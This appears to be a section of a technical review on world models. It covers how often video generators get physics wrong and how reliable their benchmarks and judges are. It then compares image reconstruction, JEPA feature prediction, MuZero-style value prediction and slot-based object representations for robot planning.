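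Further tests suggested that the generators were imitating similar training videos. After training on only very slow and very fast balls, a generator tended to turn a medium-speed ball into a slow or fast one. When the gap between the two groups was narrower, it handled most of the missing speeds correctly. Another generator, trained on fast balls moving in both directions, sometimes made a slow ball moving right turn around and move left. A slow ball barely moves over three frames, so its pixels may have closely matched a training video of a ball moving the other way.

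Kang and colleagues also tested which features the generators match first when features conflict. In one experiment, every ball in the training videos was red and every square was blue. In all 1,400 tests, the generator changed the object's shape to fit its colour, turning blue balls into squares right after the given frames and red squares into balls. In similar comparisons, the generators matched colour first, then size, then velocity, then shape. This is a poor order for mechanics, since colour has no effect on how a ball moves. The test is harsh, though, because nothing in the training videos showed that a blue ball could exist.

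The generators did better at combining familiar objects in new ways. In a busier simulation, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which gives 70 possible combinations. People judged 67% of generated videos of new combinations physically abnormal when the generator had trained on 6 combinations, 18% when it had trained on 30, and 10% when it had trained on 60. Kang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the variety of combinations, though the number of training videos also rose tenfold. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, because a picture can't always show whether a ball is a fraction of a pixel too wide for a gap.

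Generators can also fail outside their training range on tasks that don't involve motion. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained image generators and found that circles larger than any in training came out squarish. A model trained on pictures of two to seven circles could usually draw one, eight or nine, but almost never produced an empty picture. *ACWM-Phys* (2026) found a similar pattern in video models with an action input, which predicted a simple robot arm almost perfectly but got worse in unfamiliar conditions, especially with cloth. Many networks extrapolate badly, and one given positions and velocities as plain numbers might too. Kang's result is therefore good evidence that those video generators didn't learn a general law of motion, but weaker evidence about the format of what they did learn.

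### How often do current generators get physics wrong?

*Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested five generators trained on much broader data: Wan 2.2, Kling 2.5, Sora 2, Hailuo 2.3 and the fast version of Veo 3.1. Each received the first frame and a caption of a real video that showed a clear physical process, such as pouring or cutting. Two people with science or engineering degrees checked each generated video, and a more experienced checker settled disagreements. They found at least one visible physical error in 83.3% of third-person videos and 93.5% of first-person ones. The lowest error rates were 73.8% for Kling 2.5 in third person and 83.5% for Wan 2.2 in first person.

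These rates count a video as a failure if it contains a single error, however brief, so they don't measure how much of its physics is wrong. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) measured specific physical relationships instead. Eight generators each made four videos for each of 40 tasks, 1,280 in all. Software then tracked the objects and compared their motion with a physical law.

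Most of the tests use ratios, so they don't require knowing the scene's scale. For example, a ball thrown at 45° should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels, whatever its speed, and two pendulums of equal length should have equal periods, whatever their weights. The measured physics contributes up to 85 points of a video's score, and an AI model's rating of the video's visual consistency contributes up to 15. The physics points count only if the consistency rating is at least 80 out of 100, so a score of 15 can mean a consistent video with no correct physics.

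| Generator | All 40 tasks | Free fall | Pendulums of different weights | Liquid in connected vessels | Charged spheres repelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 58 | 30 | 80 | 97 | 98 |
| MiniMax H3 | 55 | 26 | 73 | 98 | 97 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 42 | 35 | 68 | 98 | 15 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 38 | 24 | 56 | 99 | 15 |
| Wan 2.2 | 36 | 23 | 36 | 93 | 15 |
| LingBot-Video | 32 | 34 | 19 | 97 | 11 |
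| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 32 | 24 | 52 | 95 | 15 |
| CogVideoX 1.5 | 19 | 18 | 40 | 94 | 15 |

The scores vary so much between tasks that the models seem unlikely to have a general ability to simulate physics. All eight did well on connected vessels, where a nearly still picture can be correct. None got any credit for physics on the task in which ice with a stone inside it melts and the water level should fall.

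Newer generators usually do better, but not always. Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax H3, both from 2026, lead the table, and the oldest model, CogVideoX 1.5, comes last. But LingBot-Video, also from 2026, scores below the older Wan 2.2. *WorldBench* (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the acceleration of falling objects in videos from successive versions of Nvidia's Cosmos. In simulated scenes of a straight drop, the average was 7.5 m/s² for one version of Cosmos 1, about 4.3 for Cosmos 2 and 10.5 for Cosmos 2.5, against a true value of 9.8. An online model can also get worse without a change of name, as Sora 2 did on one physics test, where its results were notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025.

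### Can the judges be trusted?

In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited a widely used test that compares generated videos with films of real experiments. They found that more than a third of the prompts were unclear, and some were wrong. Some films also contained movement unrelated to the experiment, which counted towards the score. Fixing these problems and changing the scoring formula moved Wan 2.2 from first to third among six generators. Sora 2 gained the most from better prompts, largely because they reduced unwanted camera movement, which had lowered its earlier scores.

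Researchers also disagree about what a prompt should reveal. Rädsch and colleagues want it to describe the set-up without giving away the result. *PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) includes the expected result in its prompts, for example that a ball rolling across a table falls off the edge. This makes the videos easier to mark, but it tests a generator's ability to depict a given outcome more than its ability to predict one. Even with this help, none of the eight generators tested averaged above 3.3 out of 5, and they scored lowest on moving solid objects.

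AI judges miss many errors that people notice. In *Physion-Eval*, Gemini 3.0 Pro failed to identify the problem in more than 74% of third-person and 90% of first-person videos with clear faults. AI judges can also report errors where there are none. Lin and colleagues describe a video of a teapot turning in front of a mirror. People rated its reflection 4.7 out of 5, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rated it 1. Lin and colleagues trained their own judge on human ratings and reduced the average bias from 16.6% to 3.3%. But this measure compares average scores, so a judge that was too harsh on some videos and too generous on others could still look unbiased.

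Human ratings are not fully reliable either. Gao and colleagues found that two people ranked the videos in a pair the same way 57% of the time, counting shared ties as agreement. The measuring software agreed with a person on 52% of pairs, and an AI judge did so on 43%. The software gave animations with correct physics an average score of 97.5 out of 100, so it rarely faults clean examples. Generated videos are messier, and a tracking mistake in one could look like a physical error. Still, judging errors are unlikely to explain the main result, because trained people, ordinary viewers and measuring software all find frequent faults in generated videos.

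### Wrong motion, lost objects and faulty pictures

In a predicted video, the dynamics may be wrong, an object may fail to reappear after being hidden, or the motion may be right but the picture wrong. These errors matter differently for an internal model.

The best evidence that video generators get dynamics wrong comes from falling objects. Upadhyay and colleagues found that generated objects usually follow realistic paths, such as straight drops and parabolas, but with the wrong acceleration. In simulated drops, the average was 5.8 m/s² for Kling 3.0 and 1.2 m/s² for Runway Gen-4.5, compared with 9.8 m/s² in a real fall. Some of the low values could be due to slow motion, because the generators received only a still image, which doesn't show how fast the video is meant to play. A real fall shown at half speed appears to have a quarter of the normal acceleration, about 2.5 m/s².

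Slow motion can't explain all the errors. Cosmos saw several frames of each scene before continuing it, and its results still varied widely between videos. The free-fall test by Gao and colleagues also allows for any steady playback speed, because it checks only that the distance fallen grows with the square of the time. All the videos passed the consistency check, yet their average score was 27, and up to 15 of those points came from consistency.

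Lost objects were one of the two most common types of error in the first-person videos of *Physion-Eval*. *WorldBench* includes scenes where objects pass behind columns or walls, and scores how far their outlines overlap with those in the true video. This is a poor test of whether the generator keeps track of them, because a ball that comes out slightly late may have no overlap with the true ball, the same as one that has vanished. Generators can also fail to keep visible objects separate. In *Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025), a fine-tuned Cosmos model merged several objects into one mass before they touched, and often left objects hanging in the air when the researchers removed the ground. A model with an explicit three-dimensional state handled both cases.

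The ball's change into a square in Kang's experiment is an error of appearance. *PISA Experiments* (2025) similarly lists wrong falling paths separately from implausible changes in appearance in videos of dropped objects. A model that draws objects more faithfully doesn't always predict their motion better. When Li and colleagues trained six generators to show a swinging lamp, Cosmos and HunyuanVideo drew the lamp more faithfully than Wan, but Wan predicted its motion more accurately.

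Errors in appearance may do little harm to planning if the model still predicts where the object ends up. But training a model to get appearance right may make it less useful for planning. In *FloMo*'s (2026) robot experiments, a robot using a model that predicted three-dimensional motion pulled a string to a target in 7 of 10 attempts, although the model's robot training data did not include this task. No competing method succeeded in more than 1 in 10 attempts.

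### Can a generator know more than its videos show?

A November 2026 experiment by Li and colleagues gives the best reason to think so. They fine-tuned Wan 2.2, HunyuanVideo 1.5, Helios, Cosmos 3 Nano, Kandinsky World Model 1.0 and SANA-Video 2.0 on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. Each model had to generate 12 seconds of video from a first frame and the ceiling's movement. The loss contained no physical law. Before this training, none of the six could produce a normal swing.

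The researchers then checked three features of the motion. The lamp should swing most when the ceiling shakes near the lamp's natural frequency. It should stay on an arc, because its rod can't stretch. And wide swings should take longer than narrow ones:

T(θ₀) ≈ Tₙ (1 + θ₀²/16)

Here Tₙ is the period of a very small swing and θ₀ is the largest angle, in radians. Raising θ₀ from 10° to 60° lengthens the period by 7.1%. This effect is easy to miss in training, because the correction for it amounts to only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement. Yet after seeing two seconds of true motion, five of the six generators reproduced all three features, while SANA reproduced only the first.

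Most of the models failed when they had to start from a single frame. HunyuanVideo left a lamp hanging motionless at 60°. When it was given two seconds of a swing ending in that same position, it continued the swing, with a longer period at wider angles. Only Wan reproduced the longer period from a single frame, in three of four runs. A single frame doesn't show velocity, and in training the lamp had always started at rest, so a lamp released from a wide angle was an unfamiliar starting state. HunyuanVideo therefore failed to set up the right state, though to a viewer the motionless lamp would look like an error in its dynamics.

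The generators mostly lengthened the period of wide swings even when the researchers replaced the true swing with a false one whose period didn't depend on its width, so they weren't simply copying the rhythm of the frames they had seen. They also responded to changes in the shaking. When the researchers halved, switched or stopped it midway, Wan followed the change accurately in 60 of 63 cases. After fine-tuning, Wan works as a forward model that takes the ceiling's movement in place of a motor command.

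These results partly conflict with Kang's. When the lamps were longer or shorter than any in training, Wan, HunyuanVideo and Helios gave them periods that were also outside the training range, always in the right direction. A generator that imitated its nearest training example would not have done this. Earlier training on ordinary video seems to explain much of the difference. Kang's generators had no such training. Li and colleagues also trained two other networks without it, and these fitted the training task more closely than Wan but extrapolated correctly in fewer than half the cases. When given three lamps, the two networks merged them into one. However, the new lengths were only 14% to 17% outside the training range, and the models still had difficulty with brief events. When a rocking block hit the floor in video from a version of Wan trained on such blocks, it lost only 31% as much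 speed as it should have.

The study doesn't show that the generators have variables for position and velocity, because Li and colleagues count a law as learned if the motion obeys it in new cases, whatever form the law takes inside the network. Their set-up also has a very modal kind of memory. The generators make video in two-second segments, each starting from the frames of the previous one. If an object stayed hidden for a whole segment, the frames would contain no record of where it was. The five-frame table in the example of the ball behind the screen has the same weakness.

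*DreamTraj* (2026) examines a generator more directly, by reading an object's path and orientation from the generator's latents before the decoder turns them into frames. Given an instruction such as moving a shampoo bottle to the left, it produced paths even for phone photographs and a scene from a video game, though there were no true paths to compare these with. The latents evidently contain useful information about where objects will go. But like other probes, *DreamTraj* doesn't show that the generator uses this information to draw its frames. Showing that would take an intervention, such as moving a hidden ball's position in the latents.

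## Does predicting abstract features help planning more than predicting images?

A robot that has to pick up a cup needs to predict where the cup and its gripper will be. A video generator also predicts the reflections on the cup and the pattern on the tablecloth, which takes computing time and may not help. Many researchers therefore train models to predict learned features of the next observation, or only the rewards that follow an action. Whether this helps planning depends on which details the training lets the model leave out.

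### Three things to predict

The Dreamer family of agents learns by reconstructing its observations. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* describes the usual parts. A memory h_t combines the previous memory, latent and action. The model predicts the latent z_t from this memory, and an encoder then infers the latent again with the help of the new observation o_t. A decoder turns the memory and latent back into an image. The basic loss at each step is

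L = −log p(o_t | h_t, z_t) + KL( q(z_t | h_t, o_t) ‖ p(z_t | h_t) )

The first term is large when the decoder reproduces the observation badly. The second measures the gap between the latent inferred with the observation (q) and the one predicted without it (p), so training to reduce it favours predictable latents. According to *VJEPA* (Huang, 2026), a model called PlaNet introduced this approach, and Dreamer added a policy that learns from rollouts in the latent space. Dreamer also learns to predict rewards.

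A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, leaves out the decoder. An encoder E turns each observation into features, and a predictor P uses the current features and action to predict the next features:

L = ‖ P(E(o_t), a_t) − E(o_{t+1}) ‖²

MuZero, an agent that plays Go, chess and Atari games, predicts neither images nor features of images. It encodes the current observation and applies a series of actions to the latent. After each action it predicts the reward, the value (the expected total of future rewards) and the policy:

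L = Σ ( reward error + value error + policy error ), summed over the steps

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes MuZero's training targets. The reward target is the reward the agent received. The value target is the sum of several real rewards and an estimate of the rewards that follow. The policy target is how often MuZero's search tried each action.

Suppose a robot pushes a red cup across a table while a television plays in the background. A model that reconstructs images has to encode the television picture, because errors there add a lot to its training loss, but it can leave out the cup if the cup is small. A JEPA can drop the television picture because it's hard to predict, but it can also drop anything else whose absence makes prediction easier. MuZero can drop everything that doesn't affect reward, value or policy, so its latent state may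 not represent a second cup that matters only for tomorrow's task.

Huang tested a version of the television case in a small simulated system with strong, irrelevant noise. The models that predicted features filtered out the noise, but it ruined the representations of the models that reconstructed their observations.

### How a feature predictor can learn nothing

In a JEPA, the network produces the targets it is trained to predict, so training can reduce the error by making the targets easier to predict. Suppose the encoder outputs a ball's position multiplied by a number c, and the predicted position is always wrong by one cell. The squared error is c², which is 1 when c is 1 and 0.01 when c is 0.1. Training can therefore lower the loss by shrinking c, without improving the prediction. At c = 0, the loss is zero and every frame has the same features, which is called representation collapse.

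*Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) describes two main remedies. One is to freeze an encoder that has already been trained on something else, so that training can't change the targets. The other is to train the encoder and predictor together but add a penalty when the features bunch up. LeWorldModel (LeWM) uses a penalty called SIGReg, which pushes the features towards a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction. In the ball example, this would stop c from shrinking.

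Reconstruction and reward prediction also guard against collapse, though reward prediction does so only if the rewards differ between situations.

### Planning by sampling

Once a model can predict the effects of actions, an agent can plan by trial and error inside it. A common procedure is the cross-entropy method. Suppose a gripper is at position 0 on a rail and the goal image shows it at position 6. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the latent be the position itself, and let the model predict that each action adds its own value to the position. The planner proposes five random plans of two actions and rolls each one out:

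| Plan | Predicted end position | Distance from goal |
|---|---|---|
| +1, −2 | −1 | 7 |
| +3, +1 | 4 | 2 |
| −1, +2 | 1 | 5 |
| +2, +3 | 5 | 1 |
| +4, +5 | 9 | 3 |

The planner keeps the best two plans, (+3, +1) and (+2, +3), and averages them to get (+2.5, +2). It then draws five new plans around this average, with less spread than before. If the best two are now (+3, +3) and (+2.8, +2.6), their average is (+2.9, +2.8), which ends at 5.7. After a few such rounds, the robot carries out only the first action. If the gripper sticks and moves by 2 instead of 2.9, the next camera image shows this, and the planner starts again from 2.

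In a real system, the latent is a long list of numbers, and the planner measures the distance between the predicted features and the features of the goal image.

### A robot that plans with features

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applied this procedure to real robot arms. The researchers first trained an encoder on 22 million videos and images. They then froze it and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, including failed attempts. These recordings had no rewards or task labels, but they included seven numbers giving the gripper's position, orientation and opening. Each action is the change in those numbers. The loss adds the error of one-step predictions to the error of a two-step rollout, which trains the predictor to handle errors in its own earlier predictions. The resulting model is called V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

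The researchers tested it in two labs that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained to imitate demonstrations. In one lab, they also compared it with a version of the video generator Cosmos that they had fine-tuned to take the arm's actions as input.

| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, one lab | V-JEPA 2-AC, same lab |
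|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

Planning with V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds per action, compared with 4 minutes for Cosmos on the same kind of graphics card, even though V-JEPA 2-AC evaluated ten times as many candidates (800 in each of ten rounds). That is about 0.002 seconds per candidate, against 0.3 seconds for Cosmos. Cosmos would have needed about 40 minutes per action to evaluate as many candidates as V-JEPA 2-AC.

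The gain in speed is clear, but the success rates don't isolate the effect of predicting features. Cosmos had different training data and a different design, and its planner had far fewer candidates to choose from. The researchers also measured the distance to the goal in Cosmos's own latent space rather than between raw images.

For the longer pick-and-place tasks, people also supplied two intermediate goal images, and the system switched between goals after a fixed number of steps. In the comparison with Cosmos, both planners looked only one action ahead. This still counts as planning, but people had already divided the pick-and-place tasks into stages.

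### Abstract features can keep the layout of a picture

V-JEPA 2-AC's features are only partly abstract. For each 256 by 256 pixel frame, the encoder produces a 16 by 16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell. That is about 360,000 numbers, more than the roughly 197,000 colour values in the frame. The features leave out some detail but keep the layout of the picture, and no part of the grid is reserved for a particular object, such as the cup or the gripper.

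The model also depends on the camera's viewpoint. It has to work out from the image which way "left" or "forward" moves the arm, and this is often impossible when the robot's base is out of view. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. If the camera moved, an amodal model of the arm would still predict the same arm movement, and only its mock measurement would change.

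Planning seems to work better when features keep the image's spatial layout. In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) built world models on several frozen image encoders and tested them in simulated tasks. With one encoder, DINOv2, they compared a grid of features with a single vector summarizing the whole image. In PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, planning with the grid succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 44% for the single vector. In a simple maze, where there was little to track besides the agent, the success rates were 98% and 96%.

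Zhou and colleagues also compared DINO-WM with DreamerV3. DreamerV3 did slightly better in the two navigation tasks, with 100% in both against DINO-WM's 98% and 96%, but much worse in PushT, with 30% against 90%. The researchers trained DreamerV3 without rewards and planned with its model instead of using its policy, which is not how it usually works. TD-MPC2, which relies on rewards to shape its latent, failed in every trial of the four tasks scored by success rate. Without rewards, little in its training pushed it to represent different situations differently.

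A better-controlled test added a reconstruction loss to DINO-WM, and success in PushT fell from 92% to 80%. If this test used 50 trials, like the main ones, that is 46 successes against 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The encoder was also frozen, so the test shows only that reconstruction didn't help the predictor, not whether it would have produced a better or worse encoder.

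### What makes these planners succeed

Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, varied the parts of such systems one at a time. Models that received two frames, and so could infer velocity, did much better than models that received one. DINO encoders did better than V-JEPA encoders, which Terver and colleagues attribute to sharper boundaries between objects in DINO's features. When an object moves, only a few cells of the grid change, so the predictor has less to learn.

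Adding the robot's readings of its own position also helped. Without them, an arm in one set of tasks got close to the goal and then wavered, because small movements barely changed the image features. Grush's amodal version of Mel's robot used joint angles as its variables, and this image-based model does better when it receives similar information directly.

Terver and colleagues also found that a model can accurately predict a long series of actions and still produce plans that fail. One reason is that the distance between two sets of features may be a poor guide to progress. Hu and colleagues point out that success in moving an object depends on its position and orientation relative to the goal, but these may contribute little to the total distance. They improved planning by reshaping the features.

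The scoring rule can also make a good model look bad. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang studied planners that predict many steps ahead but carry out only the first few before planning again. If a plan is scored by its final predicted state, the score depends on a state the robot never reaches under that plan. In PushT, scoring plans by the predicted state after the steps the robot carries out fixed the planning without changing the model.

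*RoboJEPA*, from October 2026, appears to point the other way, since it found that better prediction goes with better planning. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on 23 data sets from 12 kinds of robot. Prediction error fell in a regular way as the computing used for training (C) increased:

L(C) = A · C^(α − γ ln C) + E

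A, α and γ are fitted constants, and E is the error that remains however much computing is used. Planning success in simulated tasks rose with accuracy. Only models with at least 2 billion parameters could solve tasks that required handling objects and planning beyond the next obvious step. On the real robot, smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. The robot worked from a single image of the final goal, without the intermediate images that V-JEPA 2-AC needed.

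The two studies are compatible. All the RoboJEPA models used the same frozen encoder, so a lower error meant a more accurate prediction of the same features. When encoders differ, a low error may only mean that one set of features is easier to predict. The encoder mattered for RoboJEPA too, since its predictors improved steadily with V-JEPA 2.1's features but not with those of the older V-JEPA 2.

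### Dropping detail at the right level

For long tasks, a model may need several levels of abstraction. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several JEPAs. Each level has its own latent space and predicts further ahead than the one below. The top level plans towards the goal, and its first predicted state becomes the goal for the next level down. The lowest level chooses the actual movements.

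In a simulated maze, a four-legged "ant" reached its goal in 73% of trials with a three-level model, compared with 18% with a single-level model. The three-level model also used less computing for planning. Probes could read the ant's location from every level, but its leg positions became harder to read at higher levels. The legs swing too fast to predict far ahead, while the body moves slowly through the maze. Training therefore removed detail that a route planner doesn't need, without any labels marking the legs as unimportant.

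Abstract features alone didn't produce the improvement. A single-level planner that scored its plans in the third level's latent space succeeded in only 22% of trials. A hierarchy that used one latent space for all its levels did better than a single level, but only about half as well as H-JEPA in the ant maze. The full improvement there depended on both dividing the task into stages and giving each level its own latent space.

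Whether the sorting is useful also depends on the environment. In the datasets where robots handled objects, everything moved at similar speeds, and the higher levels dropped little information. In PushT, the three-level version did badly even with the most computing power, probably because the short training episodes gave it too little data.

### When the features leave out what matters

Preventing collapse guarantees that the features differ between frames, but they may still omit physical variables that planning needs. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) calls this "physical representation laziness". It found that training the features to encode these variables improved both prediction and planning.

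*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a severe failure of LeWM, which succeeds in 98% of PushT trials. After training on SLIM, a new set of tasks in which a small disc has to push one of several small objects to a coloured zone, LeWM succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials. Probes couldn't find the position of the disc or the objects in its features, and its predictions were no better than assuming that nothing would change.

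The cause was that actions changed so little of the frame. Random actions changed 0.64% of it per prediction step in PushT and 0.37% in SLIM, where the disc rarely hit anything. Ignoring the disc and the objects therefore added little to the model's prediction error. SIGReg kept the features spread out, but the spread could come from the fixed layout of each scene. Making the objects twice as wide didn't help, but success rose from 0.5% to 53% when the researchers made more of the frame respond to actions.

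They also found a remedy that didn't require changing the tasks. During training, a small extra network predicted each action from the features before and after it, which forced the encoder to represent what the action had changed. Success rose to 35% overall, though most of this came from tasks that only required moving the disc. On the harder pushing tasks, it rose from 0.3% to 16%, while a simple controller with access to the true positions solved them all. The extra network gave no benefit when the actions were shuffled, so the gain came from information about the actions rather than from the extra training.

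Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, argues that a latent can contain enough information for prediction but not for control. Suppose a robot sees a label showing which of two sealed boxes contains glass, and someone then covers the label. The boxes look the same from then on, whatever the robot does, so a latent that omits the label can still predict every later image. But if the robot loses points for breaking glass, the best way to handle each box depends on what the label showed.

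This gap would close if the model also had to predict the points exactly, because it would then have to remember the label. Huang proves that latents trained without reconstruction can be sufficient for optimal control, which is consistent with Kim's argument that predictive latents need not be sufficient. In practice, predictions are approximate, and SLIM shows that a model can lose all the information the planner needs even when its training error is small.

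### Training only on what decisions need

MuZero looks like the obvious solution, since it trains the latent to predict rewards, values and actions directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that under value equivalence, the theory behind this approach, a model can be right about values while being wrong about observations.

For example, suppose an action leads to room A, worth 4 points, or room B, worth 8, with equal probability. A model that always predicts an imaginary room C, worth 6, gives the correct expected value. But if a new task makes A worth 0 and B worth 10, the correct value falls to 5, which can't be worked out from room C. Requiring correct values for more tasks and policies rules out more wrong models, until only the true transition model is left. The theorem by Richens and colleagues supports a similar conclusion about agents with many goals.

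He and colleagues tested how accurate MuZero's model is in three simple environments: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout. They rolled the model out for a few steps and compared the predicted rewards with the real ones. For actions that MuZero tended to choose, short predictions were very accurate, though the errors grew with each step. The errors were larger for action sequences that MuZero was unlikely to choose. Early versions of the model were also bad at evaluating the better policies the same agent learned later, at least in the pole and spacecraft tasks.

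This limits what planning can discover. MuZero normally uses its learned policy to decide which actions its search should explore. When He and colleagues made the search treat all actions alike instead, the search worked to some extent in the pole task but failed completely in the other two. The same search with a perfect model of the environment did much better. In this test they also replaced MuZero's learned value estimates with random rollouts to isolate the transition model's contribution, so the result doesn't measure how well the complete agent plans.

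Besides saving time, MuZero's policy therefore keeps the search close to familiar actions, where the model is accurate. The model helps MuZero refine its existing strategy, but it would work poorly for planning a very different strategy, and even worse for a task with different rewards.

### The case for keeping reconstruction

A model that reconstructs its observations has to keep information that could be useful for tasks nobody has chosen yet. If there is a second cup on the table, for example, the latent has to encode it so that the decoder can draw it. Kim accepts that reconstruction can help when a task depends on geometry, but considers it a burden when a model uses limited capacity on irrelevant detail. He et al. suggest that models trained on richer targets than MuZero's may generalize better when data are scarce, though they didn't test this.

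Reconstruction has also worked well in practice. According to Wang and colleagues, DreamerV3 trained stably in more than 150 environments without manual tuning, and an earlier version learned on a real robot. These agents also predicted rewards, so the results support combining prediction targets more than they support reconstruction alone.

A decoder can be added after training to turn predicted features into images that people can inspect, so the need to inspect predictions is a weaker reason to train with reconstruction, though it is another common one. Zhou and colleagues trained a decoder on DINO-WM's frozen features, and its images were closer to the true future frames than those from the video-generating model they tested. The features had evidently kept most of what was visible, even though the predictor's training did not require it to produce images.

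Reconstruction also doesn't prevent a model from losing small objects, because they add little to the pixel error, just as the disc in SLIM added little to LeWM's prediction error. Strohm and colleagues compared versions of LeWM with and without the extra network, but not a version that reconstructed the scene. Training all three versions on the same SLIM data would be a more direct test of whether reconstruction keeps objects in the latent.

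## Do representations divided into objects help, and do they arise on their own?

Designers can also build a latent out of parts, one for each object, so that even a small disc gets its own part. The main argument for this is that a model can then reuse what it learns about one pair of objects in new scenes.

Suppose three objects can each be in one of ten positions. There are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible configurations, and a model that treats each one as a separate case has to learn what follows from each. A model with a separate variable for each object can describe the same scenes using three variables with ten values each. If objects affect one another only in pairs, this model can learn one rule with 10 × 10 = 100 cases and apply it to all three pairs. With five objects there are 100,000 configurations and ten pairs, but the rule still has 100 cases.

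The saving depends on the objects obeying the same rules and interacting mostly in pairs. The problem for other designs is also smaller than this comparison suggests, because a single vector for the whole scene doesn't have to list every configuration. Othello-GPT has no built-in part for each square, yet it learned a separate direction in its activations for each one. So it is an open question whether designers gain anything by building in separate parts for objects.

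### How slots divide an image

Slot attention, which Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the usual way to learn such parts from images. *Slot-MPC* (Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2026) uses a video version of it to control simulated robots. An encoder turns each image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each patch of the image. The model also has a fixed number of slots, which are vectors with learned starting values.

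In each round, the model first scores how well every slot matches every patch. It then divides each patch among the slots:

share of patch l for slot n = exp(s_nl) / Σ exp(s_ml), summed over all slots m

Here s_nl is the score for slot n and patch l. If two slots have scores of 2 and 0 for a red patch, their shares are 0.88 and 0.12. The slots compete because a larger share for one leaves less for the others.

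Next, each slot takes an average of the patches, weighted by its shares. Suppose the first slot has 0.88 of each of two red patches and 0.12 of a blue one. These add up to 1.88, so each red patch supplies 47% of the average and the blue patch 6%. A small recurrent network uses the average to update the slot. The slot is now more like the red patches and will usually get a larger share of them in the next round. Spieler and colleagues run three rounds on the first frame and one on each later frame. Each new frame starts from the previous frame's slots, which helps a slot keep representing the same object.

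The model is trained without labels for the objects. A decoder renders each slot separately and combines the results into one image, and training reduces the error in that image. One slot usually ends up with the background, and the others may not each hold exactly one object.

A transformer predicts the next slots from the slots so far and the robot's actions, and it can feed its predictions back in to make a rollout. It uses the same weights for every slot, so what it learns about a gripper touching one cube can carry over to another. But the order of the slots is arbitrary. If the red cube is in slot 1 in the prediction and slot 3 in the goal image, the planner has to match those two slots before it can measure the distance to the goal.

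Slots make a model object-centric but not necessarily amodal. Each slot has to store whatever the decoder needs to draw an object, including its colour and its place in the picture, so moving the camera could change the slot's contents even if the object stayed still.

### Do planners do better with slots?

Spieler and colleagues tested Slot-MPC on four simulated tasks: pressing a button, pulling a lever, stacking two blocks and putting a square nut on a peg. A policy trained to imitate expert demonstrations first proposes a series of actions. The planner then calculates how a small change in each action would affect the predicted distance to the goal, and adjusts the actions to reduce that distance. This gradient-based method improves a single plan instead of comparing many, as the sampling method described earlier does. The table gives success rates over 50 episodes.

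| System | Button | Lever | Stack | Nut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot-MPC | 64% | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| Same system with one vector for the whole scene | 62% | 48% | 20% | 4% |
| Slot-MPC's policy without planning | 64% | 52% | 36% | 18% |
| Slot-MPC with planning by sampling | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| DreamerV3 | 64% | 56% | 30% | 0% |
| DINO-WM | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second row gives the fairest test of slots. Slots made little difference with the button and lever, but raised the number of successes from 10 to 21 in stacking and from 2 to 11 with the nut. Much of this gain probably came from a better policy, since the policy also uses the slots. Planning added only three successes in stacking and two with the nut, and these differences could be due to chance.

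DINO-WM's scores of zero are only weak evidence that slots help, because it planned by sampling with no policy to guide it. Slot-MPC did almost as badly when it planned by sampling, even with its policy's help. In DINO-WM's usual test, where the goal is only 25 steps away, DINO-WM scored 56% on the button task but no more than 10% on the others. Slot-MPC scored 80%, 86%, 38% and 18% in the same test.

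Slots reduce the computation needed for planning. Slot-MPC describes a scene with four slots of 128 numbers each, 512 in all, while DINO-WM uses a grid of about 75,000 numbers. One planning step took Slot-MPC 0.4 seconds with gradients and about 4 seconds with sampling, compared with 144 seconds for DINO-WM, though differences in the planners' settings may explain part of the gap.

*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) made a better-controlled comparison on PushT, starting every model from the same frozen image features. DINO-WM, which predicts the whole grid of patches, succeeded in 91% of trials. Replacing the patches with slots but keeping the same kind of predictor lowered success to 61%. A different predictor, which fills in all the future slots together, raised it to 76%.

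They then made training harder by masking an object, hiding its slot in every past frame except the first. The model had to work out the missing part from everything else. The pusher's movements, for example, are a good clue to the missing path of the T-shaped block. Masking raised success to 89%, close to DINO-WM's result, using about 1% as many input features. Planning for 50 trials took 673 seconds instead of 5,763.

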